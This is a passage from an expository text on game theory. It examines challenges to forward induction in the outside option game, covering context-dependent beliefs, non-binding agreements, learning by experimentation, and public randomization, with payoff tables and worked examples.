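The three-round argument assumes that player 2 considers every belief player 1 might hold. Battigalli and Friedenberg (2012), in *Forward induction reasoning revisited*, drop that assumption. In their example, player 2 in the outside option game is a woman whose society has a "lady's choice" convention. Everyone thinks that if the woman gets to move in a battle of the sexes, she will aim for her favorite match, and everyone knows that everyone thinks so.

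In this society, player 1 is always certain of R, so a rational player 1 never goes in. If player 2 sees In, he or she cannot explain it as a rational choice, so strong belief in rationality no longer restricts what player 2 expects. Player 2 may expect B and answer with R, so Out is consistent with forward induction reasoning. Allowing the players more possible beliefs eliminates Out again, because some of those beliefs would make it sensible to go in and play T.

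Battigalli and Siniscalchi had found the same effect in 2002 and treated it as a pitfall of models that leave out some beliefs. Battigalli and Friedenberg treat the missing beliefs as part of the context in which people play. They characterize the results that forward induction reasoning can produce across all contexts with pairs of strategy sets, one for each player. Each strategy in a player's set is optimal under some belief that puts probability one on the other player's set as long as play is consistent with it. Any other strategy that is optimal under the same belief must also be in the set. The outside option game has three such pairs: Out with R, Out with either reply, and T with L. In their three-move centipede game, however, where the players take turns to stop or continue, the first player stops immediately in every context.

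An explicit agreement is another source of shared expectations. Catonini (2015), in the online appendix to *Non-binding agreements and forward induction reasoning*, distinguishes two ways to react when a player does something that a rational person who trusted the agreement would not do. The others can keep believing in the agreement and doubt the player's rationality, or keep believing the player is rational and conclude that the player did not trust the agreement.

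Suppose the players of the outside option game agree that player 1 will stay out and that, if she goes in, they will play B and R. If the agreement has priority over rationality, player 2 still expects B after In and answers with R, so player 1 stays out. Catonini proves that in games where players observe all earlier moves, such an agreement is self-enforcing whenever it is a subgame-perfect equilibrium and no player has a best reply that leaves the agreed path. If rationality has priority, player 2 infers T after In, and the agreement fails.

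If the players agree only that player 1 will stay out, the agreement gives player 2 no reason to expect B if she enters. He infers T, she expects L, and neither can keep believing in the agreement. The Govindan–Wilson test starts from a similar premise, that the players share an understanding only of the outcome. Whether Out is reasonable thus depends on how much of the game the players' understanding covers and on whether that understanding still holds after someone acts against it.

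A repeated game of Catonini's shows how much an agreement about the path alone can lose. Two players play the following game twice.

| | Cooperate | Defect | Punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | (5,5) | (2,6) | (0,2) |
| Defect | (6,2) | (3,3) | (0,2) |
| Punish | (2,0) | (2,0) | (1,1) |

The players agree to cooperate in the first round and defect in the second, which gives each of them 8. If both players punished in the second round after a first-round defection, the defector would get 6 + 1 = 7, so the threat would deter the defection. But a defector who punishes in the second round can never get more than 8 in total, so someone who defected in order to gain must be planning to defect again. The other player's best reply is to defect too, which earns 3, while punishing earns 2. The defector then gets 6 + 3 = 9, and the agreement fails whichever belief has priority. The Govindan–Wilson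 test also rejects this outcome.

### What players learn from experience

Daniel Clark, Drew Fudenberg and Kevin He found in *Observability, Dominance, and Induction in Learning Models* that learning theory does not in general support forward induction, although it should if players know the outcome because they have often seen it. They know of no definition of forward induction that comes with an explanation of how players acquire equilibrium beliefs, or of why players should keep those beliefs, or their trust in others' rationality, after a deviation.

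Clark and colleagues study which patterns of play persist when long-lived, very patient people in large populations repeatedly play a game with random partners. Newcomers replace those who leave, start with their own beliefs about how others play, and update them using Bayes' rule. Because they care about future payoffs, they may try a move that looks unprofitable in order to learn how others respond.

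One of their games resembles the outside option game. Player 1 chooses among three moves, renamed here Out, Probe and Enter, and player 2 replies to Probe or Enter without knowing which one player 1 chose.

| Player 1's strategy | Player 2 picks L | Player 2 picks R |
|---|---|---|
| Out | (0,0) | (0,0) |
| Probe | (−1,−1) | (−1,1) |
| Enter | (2,1) | (−5,−1) |

Probe always loses 1, so no relevant strategy uses it. Enter is relevant for the outcome Out because it breaks even when player 2 plays L with probability 5/7. The forward induction test therefore requires player 2 to be certain of Enter and answer with L, so Out fails the test.

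A newcomer may nevertheless choose Probe, since it shows her player 2's reply just as well as Enter does. If she thinks L has probability q, Enter gives her an expected payoff of 7q − 5, which is less than Probe's −1 when q is below 4/7. A pessimistic newcomer therefore expects to lose less by learning through Probe. Player 2 then sees Probe more often than Enter, and R is his best reply to the play he sees. Clark and colleagues prove that Out supported by R can persist, but their proof chooses initial beliefs that make newcomers pessimistic, so it does not show that Out must persist.

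This undermines the test's premise more than the premise of rationality. Newcomers have a good reason to choose Probe, but they do not yet know how others play, and people stop experimenting once they have learned enough. The players who know the outcome best are therefore the least likely to depart from it. The same could happen in the original outside option game. A newcomer who goes in and gives L a probability below 1/4 loses less by playing B than by playing T, and she learns the same thing either way.

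In another of their examples, nobody uses the dominated strategy, but others still think it likely. The third player can see what the second does after entering only if the first two both enter. The second player has a good way to enter and a bad one, and never uses the bad one. But because the first player rarely enters, the second rarely gets to move and has little reason to experiment. Most third players never see enough evidence to give up an initial belief that the bad way is more likely. They therefore choose the best reply to the bad way, which keeps the first two players out.

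Clark and colleagues show that merging two consecutive moves of one player does not change which patterns persist. Replacing a tree with its table can change them, because it changes what people observe. For example, suppose three players move in turn, and each can drop or pass. The first to drop gets 1 and the others get 0, but if everyone passes, all get 2. In the tree, the first player may keep dropping because the second would drop too, having moved too rarely to learn that the third would pass. If they all choose at once and see one another's choices, everyone learns to pass.

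When people play the game in normal form and observe one another's strategies, persistent outcomes satisfy backward induction. They also survive one round of deleting weakly dominated strategies followed by repeated deletion of strictly dominated ones. This second condition does not exclude Out in the outside option game. After B is deleted, R is only weakly dominated, because it does as well as L when player 1 stays out.

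Learning supports forward induction better in signaling games, where related learning models make predictions similar to those of Cho and Kreps and of Banks and Sobel. The objection is therefore strongest when forward induction is used to predict a deviator's next move.

### Public randomization

Gul and Pearce (1996) raise a different objection in *Forward Induction and Public Randomization*. They grant that the players are rational and know the outcome, but argue that forward induction loses its force if the players can see a random event, such as a coin toss, before they coordinate.

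In their example, player 1 can stop, which gives (7,7), or continue. If she continues, she picks c or d while player 2 picks e or f. The payoffs are (10,2) for c and e, (1,10) for d and f, and (0,0) otherwise. This is the outside option game with different numbers, so forward induction rejects (7,7) just as it rejects Out.

Suppose that after player 1 continues, both players see a random signal. With probability 2/3 it leads them to play c and e, and with probability 1/3 it leads them to play d and f. Continuing then gives player 1 an expected payoff of 2/3 × 10 + 1/3 × 1 = 7, the same as stopping. If she continues, player 2 can conclude that she was indifferent and is following the signal, so he has no reason to expect c after the signal for d. Continuing and always playing d would still be a mistake, but a plan to continue and play d a third of the time, as the signal directs, has the same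 expected payoff as stopping.

One could object that indifference is a poor explanation for a surprise. Gul and Pearce reply by having player 1 continue with a small probability, which she is willing to do because both choices give her 7. In equilibrium, player 2 then expects her to continue sometimes, so he has no surprise to interpret. A small enough probability brings the outcome as close to (7,7) as one likes.

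Gul and Pearce prove general versions for stage games, in which play proceeds in periods and everyone knows what happened in earlier periods. They use a deliberately severe criterion, under which an equilibrium fails if a player has a losing deviation that would become profitable under some other subgame-perfect continuation. If a public signal precedes each period, every subgame-perfect outcome still results from some equilibrium that meets the criterion. For generic payoffs, an even stricter criterion also rules out almost nothing.

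Forward induction in these games relies on gaps between equilibrium payoffs. In the outside option game, the equilibria after In give player 1 payoffs of 3, 1 and 3/4, and the outside option of 2 lies between 3 and 1. A public signal fills the gap by letting the players randomize over these equilibria, which averages their payoffs. Gul and Pearce add that long repetition among patient players, or free conversation between stages, can fill it.

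Govindan and Robson (1998), in *Forward induction, public randomization, and admissibility*, reply that the equilibrium in the key example depends on an inadmissible strategy. Continuing and then following the signal earns 7 if player 2 also follows the signal, and less if he does not. Stopping always earns 7, so it weakly dominates this plan, and a player who allowed for any chance of a mismatch would never choose the plan. They also conclude that Gul and Pearce's results do not hold if strategies must be admissible, even when all equilibria are considered.

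Their reply answers the argument as Gul and Pearce constructed it, but a public signal can still protect an outcome from the Govindan–Wilson test. Gul and Pearce's criterion requires the deviator to be exactly indifferent, whereas the test allows her to lose a little in the equilibrium that supports the outcome. An example is the outside option game with payoffs of 2, (3,1) and (1,3), modified so that after In both players see a weighted coin that lands heads 55 percent of the time. The table gives player 1's expected payoffs.

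| Player 1's plan | Player 2 always picks L | Player 2 picks L after heads, R after tails |
|---|---|---|
| Out | 2 | 2 |
| In, then always T | 3 | 1.65 |
| In, then T after heads, B after tails | 1.65 | 2.1 |

Neither plan for going in is dominated, since each is the best choice against one of player 2's replies. Suppose he answers heads with L, and answers tails with L a quarter of the time. Both plans then earn player 1 about 1.99, so she stays out. If he picked L after tails slightly more often, the first plan would earn 2 and the second less, and picking it slightly less often would do the reverse. Both plans are therefore relevant for Out. When player 2 sees In and then tails, he may give the second plan a probability of 1/4, which makes him willing to randomize as required. Out therefore passes the test without relying on any inadmissible strategy.

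Without the coin, no plan that used B could earn player 1 as much as 2. With the coin, player 1 can use B less than half the time, in a plan that could earn more than 2. Player 2 doesn't have to believe that player 1 is following such a plan, and many people would find "always T" more natural. But the test excludes only irrelevant strategies, and this plan is relevant, so the test no longer excludes Out.

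Gul and Pearce's argument does not cover signaling about hidden types, and it depends on when the random event occurs. If player 1 chooses among Out, T and B in a single move, player 1 cannot see the coin between going in and choosing how to play. B is then worse than Out whatever the coin shows, and Out fails as before. An analyst who uses forward induction to reject an outcome like Out therefore has to know not only the payoffs but also whether the players could see something random after the surprising move and whether they might use it to coordinate.
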